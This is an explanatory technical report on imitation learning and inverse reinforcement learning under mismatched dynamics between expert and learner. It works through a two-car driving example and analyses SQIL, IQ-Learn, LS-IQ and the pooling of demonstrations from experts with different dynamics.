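# Imitation Learning When Expert and Learner Face Different Dynamics

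## Learning from a driver whose car grips differently

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a learner acquires a skill from records of an expert performing it. Engineers use it where showing good behaviour is easier than writing down what makes it good. Driving is the usual example. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) listed some of what a highway driver trades off: following distance, the kerb, pedestrians, a reasonable speed and perhaps a mild preference for the middle lane. They conceded that, although they could drive, they could not confidently say how much weight each deserves.

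Almost every algorithm that infers an expert's aims from demonstrations assumes that expert and learner act in the same environment. In *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020) point out that this rarely holds in practice. Their example is an autonomous car that must learn from demonstrations on a car with different technical characteristics. The road and the aims are the same, but taking the same bend at the same speed can have a different result. What the learner can still use from such an expert depends on whether it extracts the expert's actions, the expert's valuation of those actions, or the aims behind both.

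### Definitions

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the world is in a state s, such as the position and speed of a car, and the agent picks an action a. The dynamics P(s′|s,a) give the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s. Tyre friction is part of the dynamics because worn tyres change where an action leads. The reward r(s,a) is the number the expert is assumed to accumulate, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward that arrives t steps later by γᵗ. A policy π(a|s) assigns a probability to each action in each state.

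Some researchers let the reward depend only on states. Viano and colleagues do so because how good an action is depends on the dynamics, so a learner with different dynamics should not inherit a reward for the action itself.

The Q-function is the expected total reward of taking an action in a state and acting well afterwards:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′),

where the sum runs over all next states s′, and V(s′) is the value of being in s′ and acting well from there on. The reward covers only the present step. Everything that follows comes in through the sum, and the dynamics with it.

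"Acting well" can mean always choosing the action with the highest Q-value. Much of the literature assumes something looser, a soft-optimal policy, which picks actions with probability proportional to the exponential of their Q-value:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(s,a′)/τ),

with the sum over all available actions a′. The temperature τ sets how sharply the policy favours better actions; near zero it almost always takes the best one. Formally, this policy maximises the expected discounted sum of r(s,a) − τ log π(a|s), that is, reward plus a bonus for unpredictability. The matching value is V(s) = τ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/τ), so in longer tasks the Q-function counts later bonuses too. The assumption has a practical use. An expert who always takes the best action reveals only which action that is, whereas the frequencies of a soft-optimal expert also reveal by how much it beats the alternatives.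 It underlies maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described as the most popular way of inferring rewards at the time.

One more quantity describes behaviour from the outside. The occupancy measure records how often a policy visits each state-action pair under given dynamics, with later visits discounted:

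ρ(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

The factor 1 − γ makes the entries sum to one. Viano and colleagues use the version that counts only states. Multiplying each entry by its reward, summing the results and dividing by 1 − γ gives the policy's expected discounted reward, so two policies with the same occupancy measure earn the same under any reward. The occupancy measure depends on the dynamics but not on the reward, so the same policy will generally have a different occupancy measure in another car.

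### Two cars at a bend

In this invented example, whose figures are calculated from the definitions above, a driver approaches a bend and chooses to take it fast or slow. A fast exit is worth 3, a slow exit 1 and a spin −4. There is no discounting, and the temperature is 1. When the driver goes fast, a car with grippy tyres spins with probability 0.05 and one with worn tyres spins with probability 0.5. Neither car spins when the driver goes slow.

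The approach itself pays nothing, and the episode ends after the bend, so the value of each outcome is simply its reward. For the grippy car,

Q(fast) = 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × (−4) = 2.65,

and for the worn car,

Q(fast) = 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (−4) = −0.5.

Q(slow) is 1 in both cars, so the soft-optimal driver of the grippy car goes fast with probability exp(2.65) / (exp(2.65) + exp(1)), or 0.84. Replacing 2.65 with −0.5 gives 0.18 for the worn car.

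| | Grippy car | Worn car |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a spin when going fast | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Q(fast) | 2.65 | −0.5 |
| Q(slow) | 1 | 1 |
| Soft-optimal probability of going fast | 0.84 | 0.18 |
| Share of laps that end in a fast exit | 0.80 | 0.09 |
| Share that end in a slow exit | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| Share that end in a spin | 0.04 | 0.09 |

With a single decision and no discounting, the last three rows serve as the occupancy measure. Both drivers have the same preferences, and their choices differ only because their tyres grip differently. An observer who saw only those choices might wrongly infer that one driver is reckless and the other cautious.

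### From demonstrations to behaviour

The simplest way to use demonstrations is to copy the expert's actions, which is called behavioural cloning. The learner fits a policy as it would fit any classifier, with each recorded state as an input and the expert's action as the correct output. Abbeel and Ng used a basic version as a baseline in a grid-world experiment. Their policy copied the expert's action in states where it had seen the expert and acted at random everywhere else.

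This procedure uses neither the reward nor the dynamics, so it takes little compute but can't adjust to a change of car. A learner in the worn car that copies the grippy driver perfectly goes fast on 84 per cent of laps and spins on 42 per cent, ten times as often as the driver it copied. Its average reward per lap is −0.26, compared with 0.73 for the worn car's own soft-optimal driver. Copying in the other direction is safer, but a learner in the grippy car that imitates the worn car's driver averages 1.30 instead of 2.38, because it keeps braking to avoid a danger that its tyres have almost eliminated.

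Q-based imitation fits a Q-function whose soft-optimal policy reproduces the expert's choices, then uses that policy directly, with no separate reward or further round of optimisation. From the grippy driver's laps, the learner can work out that the Q-value of going fast is 1.65 higher than that of going slow, which is the logarithm of the driver's odds of going fast. If the learner uses these Q-values unchanged in the worn car, it again goes fast with probability 0.84. At a single bend the result is the same as copying, but in longer tasks Q-based methods can also exploit how the values of successive states are related.

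In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the learner first infers a reward that explains the demonstrations, then uses that reward to compute a new policy in the environment where it has to act. This report calls the second step retraining. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm picks the reward under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for that reward, adds it to the collection, and repeats until the margin is negligible.

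If the learner in the worn car has recovered the reward values 3, 1 and −4, retraining gives it Q(fast) = −0.5 and it goes fast with probability 0.18, the right probability for that car. To retrain, it has to know or sample its own dynamics and solve a second control problem. It may also have recovered different values, since many rewards fit the same driving and only some of them give the right answer in another car.

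### Where the mismatch sits

The expert's and learner's dynamics can differ in several ways, and a result about one kind of difference may not hold for the others. The source environment is the one where the expert demonstrated, and the target environment is the one where the learner must act.

In the simplest case, the learner finishes learning from the expert in the source environment before taking the resulting policy, Q-function or reward to the target. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) studies this case for rewards, with drivers who demonstrate on a closed test track and a policy that has to work on city streets. The two environments share states, actions and reward, but may differ in dynamics, discount factor and temperature. The learner has recorded transitions from both, without rewards, and infers the reward by assuming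 that the source expert is soft-optimal. The inference therefore uses the dynamics under which the expert acted. In the example of the two cars, an engineer who knows how often the grippy car spins accounts for this when inferring the reward from its driver's laps, then installs that reward in the worn car.

In a different setting, the demonstrations come from one environment and the learner trains in another. Viano and colleagues give the learner the expert's state occupancy and the learner's own dynamics, but not the expert's dynamics. The learner then looks for a policy that reproduces that occupancy in its own environment, together with a reward that would make the policy soft-optimal. The mismatch in dynamics therefore affects the inference itself, before any transfer. The driver of the grippy car leaves the bend fast on 80 per cent of laps. In the worn car, even a driver who always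 chooses to go fast leaves it fast on only 50 per cent, so no policy can match the expert's occupancy, and a learner that requires an exact match has no solution.

In the remaining case, demonstrations recorded under several dynamics are pooled into one dataset without labels. A fleet operator might collect laps from both cars and fail to note the tyres. *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations from Agents with Varying Dynamics* (2021) deliberately uses such a mixture. In its two-dimensional driving task, the dynamics differ in the car's speed, which is either high or low. The demonstrations are 30 per cent optimal driving from the target environment, 60 per cent poor driving from the same environment, and 10 per cent driving that was optimal under the other dynamics. The learner has to handle two problems at once, because a strange manoeuvre may come from a bad driver or from a good driver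 in a different car.

Demonstrations from several dynamics can be useful. *Robust Imitation Learning against Variations in Environment Dynamics* (2022) describes a method that uses demonstrations from a few sampled dynamics to train one policy for a continuous range of them. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) go further and let the learner choose the dynamics in which the expert performs next. They reason that changing road conditions in a simulator is cheap, while a skilled human operator is expensive. Their setting differs from pooling because the learner always knows which environment produced each demonstration, and this greatly affects what it can infer.

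### Two claims and their origin

One of the two claims in the argument over Q-functions and rewards is that Q-based imitation gives inconsistent estimates when the dynamics differ. An estimator is consistent if it converges to the true quantity as data grow without limit. Whether the claim holds therefore depends on which quantity counts as the true one. With enough laps from the driver of the grippy car, the learner's estimate can converge to the correct value for that car, a lead of 1.65 for going fast. The correct value for the worn car is −1.5, and more laps in the grippy car never bring the estimate closer to it. Pooling demonstrations from both cars produces one estimate for two different true Q-functions.

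The other claim is that reward-based IRL is more robust, meaning that a learner that retrains on a recovered reward loses less when the dynamics change. Villin and colleagues measure this loss as a shortfall, which is the best value attainable in the new dynamics minus the value the retrained policy achieves there. Both values are computed with the expert's true reward and include the bonus for unpredictability. A learner that retrains in the worn car with the correct reward has a shortfall of zero.

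The idea behind this second claim goes back to *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000), which set out the problem of extracting a reward function from observed optimal behaviour. Ng and Russell called the reward, rather than the policy, "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted by Jordan Alexander in *Learning from humans*, The Gradient, 2018). Four years later, Abbeel and Ng repeated the phrase and ranked the reward above both the policy and the value function. A Q-function is a kind of value function, so their wording favours IRL over Q-based imitation. The claim matters to people who want machines to learn human aims from human behaviour, because a machine will have different abilities and act in different circumstances from the people it observed. A record of those people's aims is of little use if it holds only in the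 situations where they were observed.

The idea is plausible because a reward and a set of transition probabilities together determine the value function and the best achievable behaviour, so anyone who has the true reward can work out how best to drive a new car from that car's dynamics. But Abbeel and Ng presented the idea as a presupposition of reinforcement learning and did not prove it. They proved that their learner performs nearly as well as the expert in the environment of the demonstrations, and they acknowledge that it may do so without recovering the expert's reward. More than two decades later, Villin and colleagues still say only that a reward can transfer "in principle", because demonstrations under one set of dynamics leave part of the reward undetermined.

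## How imitation with a Q-function works, and where the dynamics enter

In tasks longer than a single bend, a Q-function links the value of an action to the value of the next state, and a learner can use that link to return to situations the expert demonstrated. The same link makes the fitted Q-function depend on the dynamics that produced the next states in the data. The strength of that dependence varies by algorithm, so the formulas matter here. The temperature is 1 in all of them.

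### Constant rewards: SQIL

Soft Q imitation learning (SQIL) is the easiest of these algorithms to state. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2019), in *SQIL*, took soft Q-learning, which learns a Q-function from stored transitions (s, a, s′), and changed what goes into the store. They first fill it with the expert's transitions and give each a reward of 1. The learner then acts with the soft-optimal policy for its current Q-function and adds its own transitions with a reward of 0. Each update draws half its sample from either group and reduces the squared soft Bellman error,

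(Q(s,a) − [r + γV(s′)])²,

where V(s′) = log Σ exp(Q(s′,a′)) and r is 1 or 0 according to who was driving.

The method learns action values without estimating a reward function. An action the expert took gets a high value directly, and an action that leads back to a demonstrated state gets a high value through γV(s′). As the learner improves, its own expert-like transitions enter the store with a reward of 0, which lowers the effective reward for driving like the expert. The half-and-half sampling keeps that reward from falling below one half.

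In a car-racing game, Reddy and colleagues started the learner at right angles to the track, a position absent from the demonstrations. SQIL averaged 375 points against the expert's 480, while behavioural cloning scored −45 and tended to drive straight onto the grass. From the usual start, both methods scored about 700, as did the expert. A second experiment, on a lunar-landing game, shows that SQIL's advantage comes from using both the next state and the learner's own transitions. SQIL landed successfully from an unfamiliar start in 89 per cent of attempts. The rate fell to 41 per cent with γ set to 0, which removes the next state from the formula, and to 12 per cent without the learner's own transitions.

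The dynamics therefore affect what SQIL learns, but both experiments change only where the car and the lander start. The physics are the same in the demonstrations and in training, so the correct Q-value for each state and action is also the same, and the learner only has to find it for states the expert did not visit. Fitting the car with new tyres would change its dynamics, and therefore the correct Q-values.

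### From rewards and policies to a single Q-function: IQ-Learn

SQIL fixes its rewards by hand, and Reddy and colleagues did not prove that it reproduces the expert's occupancy measure, even with unlimited demonstrations. *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021), short for inverse soft-Q learning, instead starts from the standard inverse reinforcement learning problem and rewrites it in terms of a Q-function alone.

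The starting point is a contest between a reward r and a policy π:

max over r, min over π:  E_expert[r(s,a)] − E_π[r(s,a)] − H(π) − ψ(r).

E_expert averages over the expert's occupancy measure and E_π over the learner's. H(π) is the average of −log π(a|s) under the learner's occupancy measure, and acts as a bonus for unpredictability. For any given reward, the inner minimum is reached by the policy that maximises reward plus this bonus. The outer maximum is over rewards, and favours those under which the expert beats that policy by the widest margin, while ψ penalises extreme rewards. Swapping the order of the two problems turns the objective into a distance between the two occupancy measures, minus H(π). The learner therefore tries to visit the same state-action pairs as the expert, equally often. The dynamics first enter here, because the expert's occupancy measure depends on where the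 expert's actions led as well as which actions the expert chose.

Solving the contest directly means training a policy afresh for every candidate reward. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) alternates between the two sides instead, training a classifier to tell expert from learner and using its output as the reward, which tends to be unstable. IQ-Learn avoids both by turning the Bellman equation around. Usually one has a reward and computes Q. The inverse soft Bellman equation goes from Q to the reward:

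r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[V(s′)],

with the expectation over next states drawn from P(s′|s,a). Here V(s) is the policy's average of Q(s,a) − log π(a|s). Garg and colleagues prove that, for a fixed policy, each reward corresponds to exactly one Q-function and each Q-function to exactly one reward. They can therefore search over Q-functions instead of rewards and lose nothing. The proof holds P fixed as well. Under different dynamics the same Q-function corresponds to a different reward, and this is the second place where the dynamics enter.

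Substituting the equation into the contest simplifies the learner's side. Its reward and bonus together become

E_π[r(s,a)] + H(π) = E_π[V(s) − γV(s′)] = (1 − γ)E[V(s₀)],

where s₀ is the starting state. The last step works because the value subtracted at one time step comes back at the next, so along a whole drive everything cancels except the value at the start.

The inner minimum now has a known answer. For a given Q-function the best policy is the soft-optimal one, and V(s) becomes log Σ exp(Q(s,a)). Only Q remains to be found. If ψ is a penalty on squared rewards along the expert's path, the objective is

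max over Q:  E_expert[r_Q − r_Q²/(4α)] − (1 − γ)E[V(s₀)],

where r_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[V(s′)] and a larger α means a weaker penalty. This choice corresponds to measuring the distance between the occupancy measures with the χ²-divergence, which averages squared relative differences. Garg and colleagues show that the problem has a single solution, and that its Q-function is the soft-optimal one for the reward that solves the original contest.

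That reward has an instructive form. At the solution,

r(s,a) = 2α(1 − ρ_π(s,a)/ρ_E(s,a)),

where ρ_π and ρ_E are the occupancy measures of learner and expert. It is positive where the learner goes less often than the expert and negative where it goes more often. It is a correction signal for one learner in one environment, and nothing in the derivation requires it to equal the reward the expert cared about.

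IQ-Learn works very well as an imitation method. With one demonstration of a simulated humanoid, Garg and colleagues report a score of 5,227, against 5,313 for the expert and 233 for GAIL. They also built a small test of what the dynamics contribute. The expert's one recorded run never visits one of the states, but the learner lands there by chance half the time, and one action leads straight back. Behavioural cloning earned 54 out of 100 because it had no data on that state. SQIL and IQ-Learn both earned 100.

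### What remains without the penalty

IQ-Learn also has an offline form, for learners that have only the expert's recordings and can't try anything out. The cancellation that produced the starting value holds for any policy's occupancy measure, the expert's included. So (1 − γ)E[V(s₀)] can give way to E_expert[V(s) − γV(s′)], and the objective becomes

max over Q:  E_expert[Q(s,a) − V(s)] − (1/4α) E_expert[(Q(s,a) − γE[V(s′)])²].

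The first term no longer contains the next state. Since V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s,a)), the difference Q(s,a) − V(s) is the log of the probability that the learner's policy gives to the expert's action. The first term is therefore the log-likelihood of the expert's actions, and only the penalty still depends on the dynamics. Without the penalty, IQ-Learn on expert data is behavioural cloning with the policy written in terms of a Q-function.

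SQIL has nearly the same structure. Reddy and colleagues show that its gradient matches that of a likelihood fit with a penalty on squared implied rewards, apart from one term for the value of the starting state. They argue that without the penalty, the fit does not generally give a valid soft Q-function for the dynamics and some reward. But the one-to-one correspondence in IQ-Learn implies that every Q-function is valid for some reward if the reward may be any function of state and action. This suggests that the problem with the unpenalized fit is that the implied reward can be anything, especially in states the expert never visited.

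Even in the states the expert visited, the likelihood doesn't determine the Q-values uniquely. Adding a number c(s) to the Q-values of all actions in a state raises V(s) by the same amount and changes no probability. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out that these shifts don't change IQ-Learn's unpenalised objective, so the method needs a normalisation to identify a unique reward, such as fixing the reward of one reference action in each state. The shifts are a case of potential shaping, and they matter again once a learner retrains on the reward.

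In the two-car example, the grippy driver's laps show that the value of going fast is 1.65 higher than that of going slow, but they don't fix the level of either value. Suppose each recording ends with the outcome of the bend, and IQ-Learn counts everything after the end as worth zero, as its implementation does. A very weak penalty then picks the two values that differ by 1.65 and have the smallest average square over the driver's laps. These are 0.27 for fast and −1.38 for slow, whereas the true Q-values are 2.65 and 1. Because there is no later value to subtract, they are also the recovered rewards. The grippy car's 5 per cent risk of spinning has no separate reward and is included in the 0.27, which a learner in another car would take as a reward for going fast.

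### What LS-IQ changes

On continuous control tasks, Garg and colleagues stabilised training by penalising rewards on both the expert's and the learner's transitions, although their derivation covered only the expert's. *LS-IQ* (Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues, 2023) showed that the learner then minimises the χ²-divergence between the expert's distribution and an equal mixture of the expert's and learner's distributions. This divergence is bounded, so the implied rewards are too. The objective is also a squared soft Bellman error with one constant reward for the expert's transitions and another for the learner's. With a standard penalty setting, these constants are 1 and −1, so IQ-Learn as used in practice is closely related to SQIL.

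Al-Hafez and colleagues used this to fix two weaknesses. Counting everything after the end of an episode as zero can lead the learner to end early or avoid ending, regardless of what the expert wanted. LS-IQ instead gives final states the value of collecting the relevant constant forever. It also replaces the moving target γV(s′) + 1 on expert transitions with the fixed value 1/(1 − γ), the discounted sum of an endless run of expert rewards. They justify this second change only intuitively, but it raised performance significantly in their tests.

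The fixed target removes the next state from the expert's half of the objective. Only the list of states and actions to which the learner should give the top value still comes from the expert's environment. The paper doesn't pursue what this means for the dynamics. Al-Hafez and colleagues tested LS-IQ on six simulated robots, with the same body for expert and learner.

### Expert transitions from one car, learner transitions from another

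All three derivations assume a single environment. Applying their equations separately to each set of transitions shows what happens when there are two.

Take SQIL first, on a road with several bends, so that V(s′) counts. Let w be the expert's share of the samples in which the car is in state s and takes action a. If each update treats the value of the next state as given, the least-squares solution is

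Q(s,a) = w + γ Σ [w P_source(s′|s,a) + (1 − w) P_target(s′|s,a)] V(s′).

This is the soft Bellman equation for an imaginary car. If half the data comes from expert laps in the grippy car and half from the learner in the worn car, the imaginary car spins on 27.5 per cent of fast bends, halfway between the grippy car's 5 per cent and the worn car's 50. Training would show no sign of the problem, because SQIL doesn't need the learner to reach the demonstrated states and so runs normally even on demonstrations the learner could never reproduce. Even if every next state came from the worn car, the reward of 1 would still go mostly to taking bends fast, because the expert took them fast in a car with enough grip to do so.

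For IQ-Learn the problem starts in the derivation, at the step where everything cancels except the starting value. The cancellation needs the γV(s′) in the reward and the states the learner actually reaches to come from the same dynamics. If the reward uses the source car's next states and the learner drives the target car, a term is left over:

E_π[r(s,a)] + H(π) = (1 − γ)E[V(s₀)] + γE_π[E_target V(s′) − E_source V(s′)].

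The extra term is the average difference in value between the outcomes the two cars reach. With the true values of the three outcomes and a driver who goes fast on 84 per cent of laps, it is −2.64 per lap, which equals the change in this driver's average reward from 2.38 in the grippy car to −0.26 in the worn one. With this term, the best policy for a given reward is no longer the soft-optimal policy of the Q-function that defined the reward. Finding the best policy requires solving a control problem in the target car, which is the retraining that IQ-Learn was designed to avoid.

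IQ-Learn's formula has no such term, and letting the learner practise in the worn car doesn't automatically add one. The online version estimates the starting value by averaging V(s) − γV(s′) over transitions in the store. In exact expectation, this average equals (1 − γ)E[V(s₀)] for any car, as long as all cars start in the same place. The average therefore carries no information about the worn car's dynamics, and if the penalty covers only the expert's transitions, the solution is still the grippy car's. The learner's dynamics affect the solution only when the penalty also covers the learner's transitions, and then they blend with the expert's dynamics, as in SQIL.

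| Objective | Next states in the expert's data | Next states in the learner's data |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the expert's actions | Play no part | Play no part |
| IQ-Learn, offline | Enter through the penalty | Not used |
| IQ-Learn, online, penalty on expert data only | Enter through the implied reward | Cancel out |
| SQIL, and IQ-Learn with the penalty on both | Enter | Enter, blended with the expert's |
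| LS-IQ with the fixed expert target | Play no part | Enter |

None of the rows describes a method that computes the worn car's own Q-function for the driver's reward. A learner that uses the grippy car's Q-function in the worn car does no better than a plain copy of the driver. It still goes fast with probability 0.84 and averages −0.26 per lap instead of 0.73.

### The reward inside the Q-function

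A defender of Q-based imitation can reply that the reward isn't lost, because the inverse soft Bellman equation recovers one from any Q-function. As evidence that their recovered rewards are good, Garg and colleagues report Pearson correlations with the true rewards, where 1 means a perfect linear relation. The correlations are 0.99 for balancing a pole on a cart, 0.99 for a hopping robot, 0.92 for the lunar lander, 0.86 for a running robot and 0.67 for the video game Pong. On the hopping robot, GAIL reached 0.90 and SQIL 0.72. In a small grid world, IQ-Learn also recovered much the same rewards as classical maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, and was more than three times as fast.

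These are strong results for a method that never models the reward separately. But they compare rewards in the environment where the expert performed, and the hopping robot's figure compares totals over whole episodes. The paper lists as a limitation that the recovered rewards "depend on the environment dynamics", so they can't be trivially transferred.

The way IQ-Learn reads off its rewards shows how serious this is. To avoid averaging over all possible next states, it assigns a reward to each observed transition:

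r(s,a,s′) = Q(s,a) − γV(s′).

Suppose the learner has the grippy car's exact Q-values, 2.65 and 1, and the exact values of the outcomes, 3, 1 and −4. Going fast and leaving the bend cleanly then has a reward of 2.65 − 3 = −0.35, while going fast and spinning has a reward of 2.65 + 4 = 6.65. In the grippy car these average to zero, as they should, because the approach has no reward. In the worn car, where half the fast laps end in a spin, they average to 3.15, a large bonus for going fast that is not in the driver's reward.

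Retraining on these rewards doesn't help. Each reward offsets the value of the outcome that follows, so every fast lap totals 2.65 whether or not the car spins, and the retrained learner in the worn car again goes fast with probability 0.84. The same happens in any environment, because putting r(s,a,s′) back into the soft Bellman equation cancels γV(s′) under whatever dynamics produced s′ and returns the old Q-function. To get a different policy, the learner has to average the reward over the grippy car's next states before using it in the worn car. That gives the correct reward of zero for the approach, and the retrained learner then goes fast with probability 0.18. This requires knowing the source dynamics and having correct values for the outcomes, which the likelihood doesn't determine.

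A correlation measured in the source environment would do little to reveal that the recovered reward fails under the target dynamics. Over the grippy driver's own laps, the recovered totals (2.65 for a fast lap, 1 for a slow one) have a correlation of 0.40 with the true rewards. If the same driver takes the same decisions in the worn car, the correlation is −0.17. Good driving doesn't prove that the recovered reward is accurate either. Hao and colleagues, who transfer rewards between environments, found that one variant of their method could perform as well as the best variant in the target environment while recovering the reward noticeably less accurately.

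Garg and colleagues offer a variant of IQ-Learn whose reward depends only on the state, and mention earlier claims that such rewards generalise better between environments. They tested it on imitation without access to the expert's actions, and with ten demonstrations it nearly matched the expert on the hopping robot. They did not test whether the reward transfers to new dynamics. *Reward-free World Models for Online Imitation Learning* (2024) later used the inverse soft-Q objective inside a learned model of the environment, and decodes rewards from Q with the same operator as IQ-Learn.

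### Transfer without retraining

The best case for transferring a Q-function comes from *Zero-Shot Transfer in Imitation Learning* (Caudéran, Boeshertz and colleagues, 2023). The paper combines inverse soft-Q learning (IQ-Learn) with a learned description of the scene, then uses the policy in a new domain zero-shot, meaning without further training. An encoder, trained on frames from random play, compresses each image into a few numbers that should separate what matters, such as the angle of a pole, from what doesn't, such as its colour. Offline IQ-Learn then fits a Q-function to the expert's trajectories in this compressed form.

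In the first of three tests, the learner had to balance a pole on a cart with a combination of colours it had not seen. The transferred policy scored the maximum of 500 in all 20 episodes. An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the source images and transferred without the encoder scored 55, and random actions scored 21. In the second test, which used a new background colour, the transferred policy averaged 326, compared with 458 for an imitator trained in the target domain and 60 for the agent without the encoder. In the third test, a new level of Super Mario, the transferred policy scored 306, slightly worse than random play at 353. Imitation worked in the source level, so Caudéran and colleagues attribute the poor result to the transfer.

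The success with the pole fits the algebra. A red cart and a blue cart respond to a push in the same way. If the encoder maps both to the same description, the dynamics and reward in that description don't change, so neither does the correct Q-function. The experiment shows that a Q-function can still work after a change in appearance if the encoder filters the change out. But a picture of the road doesn't show how well the tyres grip, so no encoder of this kind could correct for the difference between the worn car and the grippy one. The result therefore doesn't answer the objection about dynamics. The method already failed on the new Mario level, which differs in layout as well as looks.

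IQ-Learn's robustness tests also keep the dynamics unchanged. When Garg and colleagues moved the lunar lander's starting position to a corner of the screen, the offline version couldn't recover and tended to fly out of the frame. The online version steered back to the centre and then landed as the expert did, for an average reward of 250. Garg and colleagues found that it helped here to extend the penalty to the learner's own states, which is the setting in which the learner's transitions add information. With a robot arm whose target changed position in every episode, the online version reached 926 out of about 990 with 50 demonstrations, compared with 325 for behavioural cloning with the same number. These results are a good reason to fit Q online when the expert covered only some of the situations the learner will meet.

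More recent work on Q-based methods has focused on guarantees and on how few demonstrations are enough. *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (2025) introduces SPOIL, an offline algorithm, and compares it with IQ-Learn on pole-balancing, lunar lander and two-link pendulum tasks, using the expert recordings that Garg and colleagues released. SPOIL does about as well as IQ-Learn and better than behavioural cloning. The expert and learner have the same dynamics throughout, so the comparison doesn't test how well these methods work when the dynamics differ.

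*Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) does test a change of body. It altered the limb lengths and joint ranges of the learner's simulated robot while the expert kept the standard body. Behavioural cloning did poorly in all of these settings, which the paper attributes to the sensitivity of learning a policy directly from offline data when the dynamics shift. This result applies to offline IQ-Learn only to the extent that it matches behavioural cloning, which happens when the penalty is weak and the likelihood determines the fit. It doesn't show how well the online versions would work, because their learners also collect transitions in the altered body.

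## One Q-function for experts with different dynamics

A fleet operator who pools laps from both cars without recording their tyres fits one Q-function to two drivers. The charge of inconsistency applies most directly to this case, and it can mean two things. In the statistical sense, the fitted policy does not converge to either driver's policy. In the Bellman sense, combining one Q-function with two sets of dynamics implies two different rewards, even though the drivers share the same reward.

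### The average driver

Suppose expert k supplies a share wₖ of the data, visits state s with frequency μₖ(s) and follows the policy πₖ. With unlimited data, a likelihood fit picks the policy π that maximises

Σₖ wₖ Σₛ μₖ(s) Σₐ πₖ(a|s) log π(a|s).

If the policy can take any form in each state, the states separate. Within one state the objective is a weighted sum of log-probabilities, which is largest when the probabilities are proportional to their weights. The solution is therefore

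π(a|s) = Σₖ wₖ μₖ(s) πₖ(a|s) / Σₖ wₖ μₖ(s).

This is the average of the experts' policies, weighted by each expert's share of the data for that state. The fitted Q-function is the logarithm of this average plus an arbitrary number for each state. The estimator converges, but in general not to the policy of any one expert.

With equally many laps from the two cars, the fitted probability of going fast is (0.84 + 0.18)/2 = 0.51. The fitted lead for going fast is 0.04, but the correct leads are 1.65 for the grippy car and −1.5 for the worn one. After 10,000 laps the estimated probability will almost certainly be within 0.01 of 0.51, and more laps only bring it closer to that value, which is wrong for both cars. A learner that uses this estimate averages 1.84 per lap in the grippy car instead of 2.38, and 0.23 in the worn car instead of 0.73. Copying the other car's driver is worse, averaging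 1.30 and −0.26.

The weights matter more on a longer road. Suppose an identical second bend follows the first, whatever happens there, and the state records how the car left the first. About 90 per cent of the fast exits in the pool come from the grippy car, so a learner that leaves the first bend fast will mostly copy the grippy car's driver at the second, even if its own tyres are worn.

With continuous controls, the compromise can be an action that no expert took. The survey *Learning from Observation* (2025) notes that experts with different dynamics produce a multimodal distribution of behaviour, meaning one with several separate peaks. A learner that minimises squared error averages the experts' actions, so if one driver brakes hard and the other does not brake at all, the learner brakes gently.

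A theorem in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows how badly imitation can fail when the learner doesn't know the dynamics. The proof uses two pairs of expert and system. Each expert stabilises its own system but not the other, and the learner has too little data to tell which pair it faces. Doing nothing would keep either system stable, but would imitate the expert poorly. Any learner that imitates well destabilises one of the systems, where small errors then grow exponentially. Although the proof involves only one expert at a time, not knowing the dynamics is also the obstacle when learning from a pool of experts, whether or not the learner fits a Q-function.

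### Two rewards from one Q-function

The one-to-one link between Q-functions and rewards that Garg and colleagues proved holds for a single P. With several dynamics Pₖ, the inverse soft Bellman equation gives a reward for each:

rₖ(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ Σ Pₖ(s′|s,a) V(s′).

Subtracting one from the other removes the Q-value of the action itself:

r₁(s,a) − r₂(s,a) = γ Σ [P₂(s′|s,a) − P₁(s′|s,a)] V(s′).

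The two rewards are equal only if, in every state, every action leads to next states with the same expected value under both dynamics. Experts with the same reward can therefore share a Q-function only if this condition holds.

The two cars fail it badly. Under the true outcome values, going fast is worth an average of 2.65 in the grippy car and −0.5 in the worn one. The pooled lead of 0.04 then implies that the reward for going fast, relative to going slow, is −1.61 in the grippy car and 1.54 in the worn one. That would mean the grippy car's driver dislikes speed and the worn car's driver enjoys it, but neither is true, because the choice itself has no reward.

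In practice a learner that doesn't know about the tyres computes only one reward, because it treats the pooled transitions as if they came from one car. Pooling makes speed look safer than it is, because drivers mostly go fast when their tyres allow it. The grippy car accounts for 82 per cent of the laps driven fast, so cars spin on only 13 per cent of the fast bends in the pool, compared with 27.5 per cent for an even mix of tyres.

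This part of the problem also affects inverse reinforcement learning. A learner that knew the true reward and planned with the pooled transitions would go fast with probability 0.75 and average −0.12 in the worn car. A learner that had to infer the reward would see the drivers go fast on only 51 per cent of laps, when the true reward and pooled transitions predict 75 per cent, and could wrongly conclude that they dislike speed. The drivers do share a reward, so a learner that knew which laps came from which car could look for it, but no single Q-function is correct for both drivers, even with the laps labelled by car.

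### When pooling does no harm

If the experts share their dynamics, reward and temperature, they have the same Q-function and pooling simply adds data.

The statistical objection also disappears when the experts' policies agree. For soft-optimal drivers this requires equal leads in every state, which is a strict condition. Drivers who always take the best action need only agree on which action that is. In the example, fast is best as long as the chance of a spin is below 2/7, or about 29 per cent. A car that spins on 20 per cent of fast bends would therefore have the same best policy as the grippy car, and the pooled data would give that policy correctly. But its Q(fast) would be 1.6 rather than 2.65, so the Bellman objection would remain. That objection matters if the learner is used to extract a reward, but not if it is only used to drive.

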